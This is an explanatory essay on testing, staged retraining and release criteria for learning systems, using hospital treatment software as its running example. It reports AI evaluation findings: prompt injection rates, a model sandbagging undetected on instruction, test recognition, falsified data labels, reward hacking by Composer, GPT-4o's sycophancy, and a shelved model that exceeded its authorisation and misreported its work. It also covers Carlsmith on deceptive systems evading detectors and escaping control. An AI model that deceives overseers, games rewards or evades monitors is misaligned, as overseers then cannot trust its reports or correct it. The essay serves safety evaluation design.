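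Even if a model resists most attacks, an attacker who keeps trying may eventually succeed. In a prompt injection, someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of OpenAI's automated prompt injection attacks, and Astra resisted 99.79%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once about 98% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and about 19% of the time against Astra.

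Cheating can also ruin a test of ability. METR, a non-profit organisation, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Transformer reports that METR considered none of its figures a robust measurement. A developer who needs such an estimate to decide what safeguards a model requires must then decide without one.

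### Looking inside the system

A system can behave well in a test for reasons that won't apply later, so testers need to know why it behaved well. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning contained less evidence of misbehaviour than its predecessor's. When testers instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI did not find that Astra does this unprompted, but the result makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be.

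Interpretability research examines the numbers inside the network. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2025. The researchers found patterns of activity connected with ideas such as fake or suspicious content, and these patterns grew stronger during training. They became active when the model read emails meant to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them, the model said it was being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even with the patterns suppressed, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement.

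This experiment shows that interpretability can add causal evidence to a release decision. Anthropic changed the suspected cause and observed the effect, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense and better evidence than a correlation. But it could only suppress the patterns it had found, and a model may represent the same thing in other ways.

### Outside evaluators and OpenAI's reviews

Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to want a model released. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In a simulated study of AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, so the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.015% on the rate for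 that exercise with those instructions. However, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model so often mentioned being in a test and the time was so short.

Evaluators can partly overcome these problems with more time and access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including training data, source code and unfinished versions of models. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. These arrangements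 should produce better evidence than a three-day visit, but none of the terms ITPro describes would let the evaluators block a release.

OpenAI makes that decision in the safety reviews between its stages of release. Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it, and then went through a period of restricted use. The review before internal use already matters a great deal. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November statement, employees can connect a model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems.

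OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval, more evaluation or stronger safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. These rules date from 2025. In August 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting them.

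OpenAI has also begun to demand evidence before training continues. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as wanting "more evidence of alignment" before starting the large run that was still on hold in August. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, but admits that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration.

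### When a system recognises the test

Any inference from good behaviour in tests assumes that the system would behave the same way outside them. Models increasingly write that they think they are in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of Anthropic's trials. In Apollo's tests, the rate for Astra was 41.1% at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum, while the rate for GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at high effort. The rise hasn't been steady, since Forkast gives Apollo's earlier figures as 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two GPT-5.5 results also show how strongly the rate depends on the tests and the version. According to OpenAI's own report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

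Ordinary training can produce this habit. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers studied o3, one of the company's older reasoning models, during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also reasoned more about graders and monitors in general, even in tests where its reasoning didn't get longer. The researchers saw the same growth in more recent training runs. They think reasoning about how a task is scored may help a model earn reward almost everywhere, which would make such reasoning hard to avoid in any closed environment with a grader.

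Recognising a test matters only if the system then behaves differently, and the effect depends on which tests it recognises. If it recognises a random half of its tests and always behaves well in those, only 15,000 of 30,000 clean trials are informative, and the upper limit on its rate of harm doubles to 1 in 5,000. But if it recognises exactly the tests that offer a chance to do harm, the clean trials put no limit on how often it would do harm in real use.

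Tests become much less informative when a system can recognise them. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of the tempting situations it takes to be real, but never in those it recognises as tests. If it never recognised a test, it would pass 100 such tests about once in 38,000 attempts. If it recognises 90% of them, it passes all 100 about 37% of the time, so a pass is only weak evidence that a system is not of this kind.

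OpenAI checked whether recognising tests explained Astra's better result by repeating its comparison on only the Codex tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of all the simulated Codex tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests, so building tests from real work seems to help. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In one exercise that tempted o3 to falsify a log, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of this training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its other reasons.

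A system that recognises a test can also look worse behaved or less able than it is. A model that thinks a scenario is fake may act carelessly in it. GPT-6.2 Astra often considered that the simulated targets it attacked might not be real, and AISI doesn't know how far this explains the attacks. The explanation isn't very reassuring, because in earlier security incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their limits. thezvi suspects that Astra underperformed in biology tests because it recognised them. OpenAI's own high-level tests showed a slight decline from the previous model, while one outside evaluator found large improvements. The tests may have measured different skills, but a developer shouldn't treat a low score as proof that a dangerous ability is missing.

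### The case nobody can test safely

Even if these problems were solved and a system really was well behaved in every test, the most important question would still be open, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* That question is whether the system would refuse a real opportunity to escape human control and do catastrophic harm. A developer can't check this without giving the system the opportunity, and if the system takes it, there may be no second attempt. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes", meaning that good behaviour has to carry over from situations that are safe to test to ones that aren't.

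A closed environment is safe because the opportunities in it aren't real. Testers could try to convince the system that they are. Carlsmith thinks this might catch some dangerous systems but doubts that developers can count on it, because a system more intelligent than its testers may see through the deception and wait for a real opportunity. More capable systems can also be tested safely in fewer situations. For example, a system that is very good at manipulating people may be dangerous even in conversation with its testers.

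Carlsmith doesn't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People often trust someone not to abuse an opportunity that has never come up before. Carlsmith, for example, is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance. Engineering can also succeed on the first try, as it did when people landed on the moon. A system only needs to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every conceivable one. And developers can study an AI system far more thoroughly than a person, by running it through enormous numbers of situations and changing one detail at a time.

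Developers can also test how a system handles situations it didn't meet in training. Carlsmith imagines a system that has learned not to press a button for extra computing power, even though pressing it would help with its tasks. The system has never met fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To predict whether it will still avoid the button when it does, the developer can leave fans of several other teams out of training and see how the system behaves when it first meets them. If it behaves well each time and isn't trying to mislead anyone, there is little reason to expect it to press the button when it meets Dolphins fans.

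The 3/n rule gives a rough estimate of how much such rehearsals prove, where n is the number of different kinds of change tested, however many trials the developer runs within each. A system that copes with ten new kinds of situation in a row could still, at 95% confidence, fail in up to 26% of new kinds. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 successes in a row. The calculation assumes that having real power is another situation drawn from the same list. Carlsmith worries that it may not be, because having power could introduce influences that no safe rehearsal contains.

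Carlsmith is even more worried about systems that deliberately hide how they would behave. If a developer trains a system until a detector stops finding deception, the training may teach the system to get past the detector. He thinks it is much safer to keep the detector out of training and use it only to accept or reject the finished system. Suppose half of all training runs produce a deceptive system, and the detector catches 80% of those without rejecting any honest ones. One in six of the systems that pass is then deceptive. If training also adjusts the weights to satisfy the detector, the 80% figure no longer applies, and the number of deceptive systems that pass is unknown.

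Carlsmith recommends that a system's abilities grow only where it has no dangerous options, and that the developer then test the more capable system before giving it such options. He thinks an increase in abilities is more likely than a new opportunity to change a system's motives unpredictably. His recommendation supports offline training, in which the system learns in a closed environment and is then frozen and tested before release. Live training can make a system more capable while it already has access to the world.

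### What should stop a release

OpenAI has withheld at least one commercially important model because of its test results. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* reports that in September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model had improved in some ways but didn't quite meet the standard for staying within its authorisation or for telling users what work it had done.

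The decision to stop GPT-6.1 doesn't show how serious a fault must be to block a release. When OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. That sounds similar to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, but outsiders can't tell without a published threshold. OpenAI also wrote in the Astra system card that it would not accept a further decline in its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate good behaviour. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning, but the card hadn't said what the limit was.

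A developer can avoid this by writing down the conditions for refusal before seeing any results. For the hospital, and with small changes for a developer of language models, the following findings should be enough to stop a release:

- The lower limit on average performance is below what people achieve without the system, or the records are too unlike the new policy to give a useful limit.
- The upper limit on serious failures, multiplied by the expected number of uses, exceeds the harm that the overseers agreed to accept. At 10,000 recommendations a day, 30,000 clean trials still allow one serious failure a day, which is too many if a serious failure means a death.
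- The system deceived its overseers, disabled a safeguard or left its permitted area in any test, and nobody has found the cause. The system's own statement that it thought the test was fake doesn't count as an explanation.
- Good behaviour declines when researchers suppress the system's recognition of tests, or recognition is so common that clean results can't be interpreted. The developer should then treat those tests as missing, as Apollo in effect did.
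- Monitors miss more planted misbehaviour than the developer allowed for in advance.
- The version, instructions or tools intended for use differ from those in the tests.

If a policy fails one of these conditions, the hospital could still use it in a narrower role, provided it passes the same conditions there. The policy might show recommendations to doctors without acting on them, or cover only the kinds of patient for which the evidence is good. Narrowing the role is also the most practical answer to Carlsmith's problem. If no safe test can show how a system would use some power, such as unsupervised control of every drug pump, the hospital can withhold that power however good the other results are.

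## Adding real experiments in rounds, with a test before each

A policy that passes its tests, even for a narrow role, can start collecting the data that the hospital's records lack. The pessimistic learner gave everybody treatment A because the file held only four records of treatment B, and retraining on the same file will never change that. Live training would, but the weights would keep changing, and each new patient might get a version that nobody had tested. Working in rounds avoids this problem:

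1. Freeze the system, along with its instructions and tools.
2. Test it offline.
3. Let it collect real data within agreed limits, such as which patients it may treat, how many and with what doses.
4. Retrain offline on the old and new records together.
5. Freeze the new version and test it before anyone uses it.

One pass through steps 3 to 5 is a round. The system learns from its own experiments, but only between rounds.

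While it collects data, the frozen system should deliberately vary its choices and record the probability of each one. In a round of 1,000 patients, it might give treatment B to a random 10% and treatment A to the rest. If 75% of the patients on B recover, B's lower limit rises from 0.14 to about 0.63, above A's limit of 0.57, so the retrained policy will switch to B. If B really works only half the time, about ten fewer patients will recover in that round. Choosing at random also keeps severity from influencing who gets B, and importance sampling requires the recorded probabilities to evaluate later policies.

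A small round needs less safety evidence than a full release. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 trials without a serious failure imply a serious failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, so a round of 100 patients should have at most 0.1 serious failures on average. But the next version has different weights, so it needs its own 3,000 trials.

### How many rounds are worth having

The search for a safe dose took ten tests when the learner chose each dose after seeing the last result, compared with about 2,000 records at random doses. In a round, the learner must choose a whole batch of doses before it sees any results. With n evenly spaced doses, a round divides the remaining range into n + 1 parts and shows which part contains the threshold. After K such rounds, the width of the range is

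1 / (n + 1)ᴷ

The hospital needs 999 doses to reach 0.001 in a single round. It can also get there with two rounds of 31 doses each, because 32 × 32 is 1,024, or with three rounds of nine. The table assumes that the hospital treats one suitable patient a day and that the safety test before each round takes two weeks.

| Rounds | Patients | Harmful doses, on average | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
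| 1 | 999 | about 500 | 1,013 |
| 2 | 62 | 31 | 90 |
| 3 | 27 | about 14 | 69 |
| 4 | 19 | about 10 | 75 |
| 5 | 15 | about 8 | 85 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 150 |

Adding a second round reduces the number of patients needed by 937, and a third reduces it by another 35, while the next seven rounds reduce it by only 17 in total. An extra round shortens the search only if it saves more days of treatment than its safety test takes. With a two-week test, three rounds are fastest. If the test took only a day, any number of rounds from five to ten would take 20 days. If it took more than 35 days, two rounds would be faster than three. Waiting for delayed side effects is equivalent to a longer test, since the hospital has to wait once per round.

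Ten rounds would spare eight or nine more patients a harmful dose than three rounds would, but they would take 81 days longer. During that time, doctors would keep prescribing without the answer.

Two rounds can be nearly ideal when patients differ and the share who react badly rises gradually with the dose. On the curve used earlier, finding the midpoint with a standard error of 0.001 took about 50,000 patients at random doses, or 10,000 at the most informative dose. The hospital could first give random doses to 1,000 patients, which would locate the midpoint to within about 0.007, and then give everyone in the second round the estimated midpoint dose. The two rounds would need about 11,000 patients in total.

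### Learning from few deployments

A deployment is one use of a new policy to collect data. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, proposed counting deployments separately from data, because an algorithm can need few records and still go through an enormous number of policies. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, collects one record per policy update, so it makes between 100,000 and a million deployments on common simulated robot tasks. ME-TRPO, which trains inside learned models, makes 100 to 300. Matsushima and colleagues argue that developers need to validate every policy before deployment, because methods for safe learning often can't guarantee safety once they involve neural networks. Validating every policy would be impossible for an algorithm that deploys a million of them.

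Their own method, BREMEN, learned to control four simulated robots from scratch in 5 to 10 deployments, each collecting 100,000 or 200,000 records. After each deployment, BREMEN trains several models of the robot on all the data so far, clones the policy that collected the latest batch, and improves the clone by letting it practise inside the models. It picks a model at random for each step, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit any single model's errors. It also limits how much each update can change the policy.

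Under the same limit on deployments, the other methods, including two offline methods that the researchers reapplied after each batch, often made little or no progress. SAC without the limit needed far fewer records than BREMEN, so cutting the number of deployments can increase the amount of data required. The experiments show only that a few versions can be enough to learn a task. BREMEN starts with a random policy and has no safety test between training a policy and deploying it. A hospital would have to start from a policy trained on doctors' records and add a safety test before each deployment.

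Counting deployments also makes some other results look less impressive. Chen and colleagues added less than 6% of real data to their passive agents' datasets, but their software ran the current policy 200 times in the environment to check whether more data was needed. On a ward, each check could involve a version of the policy that needed its own safety test.

Small changes between rounds also make importance sampling more reliable. A hospital that makes larger changes may need fewer rounds, but it will know less about each new version before using it.

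Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved that some problems require many deployments however cleverly the learner uses them. They consider worlds in which d features determine the rewards and the chances of what happens next through simple weighted sums. Each stay has H steps, and each deployment collects records of N stays, where N is fixed in advance and can't be astronomically large. If every deployed policy always makes the same choice in the same situation, the worst case takes on the order of d × H deployments. If policies can randomise, it still takes on the order of

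H / log_d(NH)

with the logarithm rounded up. For 72 steps and 20 features, this expression is about 14 with 10,000 stays per deployment and about 10 with a million. The theorem leaves a constant factor open, so these aren't predictions, but they show how little a hundredfold increase in data can help.

A learner has to get through the early steps well to collect data on the later ones, so each deployment extends its knowledge by only a few steps. In Huang and colleagues' example of a treatment in several stages, patients may refuse to continue if the first stage doesn't work, leaving too few records to learn how to carry out the second.

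A hospital may need fewer rounds than this because its doctors have already taken many patients through every stage. Huang and colleagues say that the bound can fall if the starting situations cover the whole problem, although they don't assume such coverage. Their algorithms come close to the lower bounds. The one for randomised policies deploys a mixture of several policies at once, which counts as one deployment in the theory, but a safety test would have to cover every policy in the mixture.

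### A person who can block an action

Testing before a round reduces the number of dangerous actions, and a person watching during the round can stop some of the rest. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested human supervision on learners playing three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the learner chose an action that the researchers had defined as catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and the learner received a penalty. The researchers then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and supervise the learner for the next 12 to 24 hours.

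In *Pong*, the forbidden outcome was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in *Space Invaders* it was shooting one's own barriers. The learners played both games well with no catastrophes, whereas learning without supervision led to more than 10,000 in each game. In *Road Runner*, where the learner had to avoid dying on the first level, the method reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them.

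In *Road Runner*, a learner can collect more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for its pursuer, the Coyote. The Blocker probably failed to recognise the danger because that position looked so different from the others. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. The learner had found the new method by trying actions at random, not by setting out to fool the Blocker, and training had reinforced whatever the Blocker failed to stop.

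Saunders and colleagues also found a reason to freeze a system before relying on it. A comparison learner that received the penalties but was free to act never stopped causing catastrophes. Even after mastering *Pong*, a learner's probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%, because continued training made it forget what it had learned. When the researchers stopped changing the weights and made the learner always take its most probable action, it attempted no more catastrophic actions.

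The method's main cost is the person's time, which they estimate as

C = t · ρ · N

Here t is the time it takes to judge one situation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of situations the person sees for each catastrophic one. In *Pong*, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166, so the person needed about four hours. If the learner had already known how to avoid most catastrophes, ρ would have been about 100,000 and the person would have needed 110 days.

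This is a problem for the hospital, because offline training should make dangerous recommendations rare. If one recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous and a doctor takes 30 seconds to check each, collecting 120 examples would take 10,000 hours. The hospital could instead train the Blocker on dangerous recommendations from a simulator. Saunders and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a learner looks for catastrophes in simulation. But they also limited their experiments to catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, and a doctor who checks one dose at a time may not notice that ten acceptable doses will together damage a patient's kidneys.

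Since then, automated monitors have taken over some of this blocking, including those in OpenAI's tests of Astra.

### Asking before acting

A doctor doesn't need to check every recommendation if the system can detect when it needs help. Cohen and colleagues' imitator requests help when its models of the demonstrator make different predictions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proposes requesting help when the situation is unlike any that the mentor has dealt with before.

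They score the system by its chance of never causing a catastrophe, which is the product of the chances at each step:

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

This is a much stricter standard than good average performance. If every decision is 99.99% safe, the chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without a catastrophe is only about 37%. The aim is for the system's chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the number of steps T increases, while the system asks the mentor about a shrinking share of decisions.

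They first prove that this is impossible in general, because small risks add up. A system might have to treat 10,000 kinds of patient, each needing one of two treatments, with no pattern connecting the kinds. The wrong treatment carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. If the system has asked the mentor about 1,000 kinds and guesses for the others, it will choose wrongly about 450,000 times in a million decisions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is then about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

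Two assumptions make a guarantee possible. The first is that giving patient x the treatment the mentor chose for patient x′ can reduce safety by at most L times the distance between them, where L is a constant and the distance measures how much the patients differ. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of rules simple enough for an ordinary learner to learn when mistakes are harmless.

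The system keeps a weight for each rule in that class, or in a smaller set that approximates it, and lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step it picks a rule, favouring those with high weights. If the mentor has recommended that rule's action in a sufficiently similar situation, the system follows the rule; otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random, to check the rules. The weights make mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps each mistake from being very harmful.

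The guarantee improves slowly when situations are complicated. If n numbers describe each patient, the limit on questions over T decisions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, that allows 100,000 questions in a million decisions when n is 1, and about 720,000 when n is 10. A system may ask far less often in practice, as Cohen and colleagues' imitator did, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

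A hospital should worry most about the similarity assumption. Two patients may have the same age, blood pressure and temperature, while one is severely allergic to the recommended drug. The distance measure must therefore treat the allergy as a large difference. The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor, and Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding any application that has no safe mentor.

Like Cohen and colleagues' imitator, the system learns from each answer, so it has no fixed version to test. A system frozen during each round could keep the similarity check and save the doctors' answers for retraining. The proof wouldn't cover this arrangement, but the system would still query the doctors about unfamiliar patients.

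The 2024 paper left open whether a system could also earn high rewards when its actions permanently change what happens next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for that case. Its average shortfall in reward and the share of steps on which it asks for help both shrink towards zero, even though it is never reset.

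### Experiments that people carry out

A system can also help choose experiments without taking action itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to explain the world instead of pursuing goals in it. The system would suggest informative experiments, a guardrail would screen out dangerous ones, and people would perform the rest.

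Bayesian experimental design provides one way to choose. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains, it selects the design with the greatest expected utility. In symbols, the chosen design d maximises

E[ U(d, y) ]

where y is the result, which nobody knows yet, and U measures how useful that result would be. The average is over the results that the current theories predict. One common choice of U is the information gained about which theory is right.

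Suppose two theories about a drug are equally likely. At the usual dose, one predicts that 70% of patients will recover and the other predicts 50%. At triple the dose, they predict 90% and 10%. Treating one patient at the usual dose gives 0.03 bits of information on average, where one bit would settle which theory is right. Treating one at the triple dose gives 0.53 bits, almost 18 times as much. But based on what is known beforehand, that patient has a 50% chance of not recovering. A system that maximised only information would recommend the triple dose, so either the utility has to include harm to patients or the guardrail has to reject the experiment.

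A safe experiment can still be badly designed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds that these systems leave problems such as confounded comparisons and underpowered experiments largely unchecked. Publishing the code and results doesn't help if no result could have counted against the hypothesis. The survey also finds that an agent often can't identify which experiment would distinguish its hypothesis from rival ones until someone gives it much of the design.

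Testing after each round can raise the rate of false positives. If a hospital compares two equally good treatments after each of ten equal rounds and stops at the first result that passes the usual 5% threshold, it will wrongly declare a difference about 19% of the time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* says that an AI scientist must record every change to its design and use statistical methods suited to designs that change. The hospital could, for instance, require stronger evidence at each comparison.

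Experiments go more slowly when people run them, and reviewers get a chance to refuse. But a person who follows the system's instructions is carrying out its plan. If the system had goals of its own, it could propose an experiment that looked useful and also served those goals, which is one reason to have a system without goals propose the experiments. The reviewers should understand why each step is necessary and be free to substitute a simpler experiment that would answer the same question.

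### Retraining on users' responses

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, works in very short rounds. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes training Tab on these responses. In the simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

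0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

The training method needs on-policy data, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can improve it further. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. That works out to about 1% more accepted suggestions, with considerably fewer interruptions.

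Six months later, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described similar training for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each round, it collects billions of tokens from real use, turns users' responses into rewards, changes the weights, and deploys the new version only if a set of tests shows no significant regressions. In a comparison on real users, the share of Composer's edits that remained in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%.

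Jackson and colleagues use live data because the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Composer already trains in simulated coding environments, and they say this works very well. But models that imitate users would add errors of their own, which real users don't. This supports the view that closed environments are worst at reproducing people's reactions, though the figures don't show how much a longer offline run would have achieved.

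Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept the failures from counting against it. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the decline in editing through its monitoring and changed the reward.

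Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also easier to catch, because users with real work to do will complain. Complaints help when users can recognise a bad result quickly. Programmers will soon notice that an agent has stopped editing, but they may not notice a security hole for months. A five-hour cycle also leaves little time for testing. It allows up to about 1,750 versions a year, so if one version in 1,000 had a serious fault that the tests missed, users would get one or two such versions a year.

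### An update that passed its tests

Users may also like a harmful change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

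The update did well in tests on fixed sets of questions. A small group of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because the users had responded well.

Part of the trouble is that user ratings helped to train the model and were also among the measures in the A/B test. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would therefore tend to do well in both training and the test. A hospital would make the same mistake if it rewarded its software for patient satisfaction and then used satisfaction surveys to judge whether the software was safe. At least one test in each round should measure something that the reward doesn't.

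The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it had kept the old version available, but restoring it couldn't undo anything that users had already done on the model's advice.

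OpenAI later promised to treat faults in behaviour as reasons to block a release, to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates. These changes would probably have stopped this update, but a new test for sycophancy won't detect the next unexpected fault. To catch that fault, the hospital needs small rounds and staff with the authority to stop a release because something seems wrong.

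### Memory as unreviewed training

A system that keeps notes can learn during a round even if its weights are frozen, because it acts partly on those notes.

Suppose software chooses between treatments A and B by a fixed rule. It gives the one with the higher success rate in its notes and counts an untried treatment as 50%. It starts with A, which works for 60% of patients, so the first patient has a 40% chance of not recovering. If that happens, A's recorded rate is 0% and the software switches to B. If the next patient recovers, B's recorded rate will always stay above zero, so the software will never try A again. The outcomes of two patients have then given the hospital a policy of always using B, without any change to the software's weights.

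The rule in this example is deliberately crude, but a network can learn a subtler one in training. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on an expert's records, and it then experimented and learned in new worlds with its weights fixed. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy, although the company had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Staff can't test every possible memory, since 100 yes-or-no notes allow more than 10³⁰ combinations. The hospital could instead separate facts about a patient from lessons about treatment. The software needs immediate access to the fact that a patient is allergic to penicillin, but an observation that drug B seems to work better can wait for review at the end of the round. Staff would then test the lessons as carefully as new weights before the software could use them. Some notes will be hard to classify.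 For example, "This patient did well on a double dose" is a fact about one person, but it could easily influence how the software treats the next patient.

### Approving changes in advance

If every retrained version needed a full new approval, medical software could go through only a few rounds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without new applications. Some changes still require a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

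A plan for the infection software might allow retraining every three months on new records, with the same inputs and range of doses. It could require 30,000 clean trials and a lower limit on recovery at least as high as the current version's. It could also define when staff must restore the old version. Adding another drug or treating children would change the software's purpose and probably require a new application.

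The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. Under *Article 43*, a high-risk AI system that has passed its conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, needs another after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Under *Recital 128*, the first assessment must also have covered these changes. A new software architecture that may affect compliance, or a new purpose, calls for a new assessment.

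A provider that works in rounds should find it easier to meet these conditions than one whose system learns continuously, because it can test each version against the documented limits before releasing it. For medical devices that keep learning, though, it isn't clear how the AI Act's requirements fit with those of EU medical device law, as Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* explains.

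Under either approach, a regulator can approve the process for making a change before the changed version exists. The protection then depends on the tests in the plan. If the plan for the infection software measures only recovery, a retrained version could pass while recommending far more intensive care than patients need. The plan should therefore let reviewers stop a version for a fault the plan doesn't test for, and should require the manufacturer to report that fault and add a test for it before the next round.
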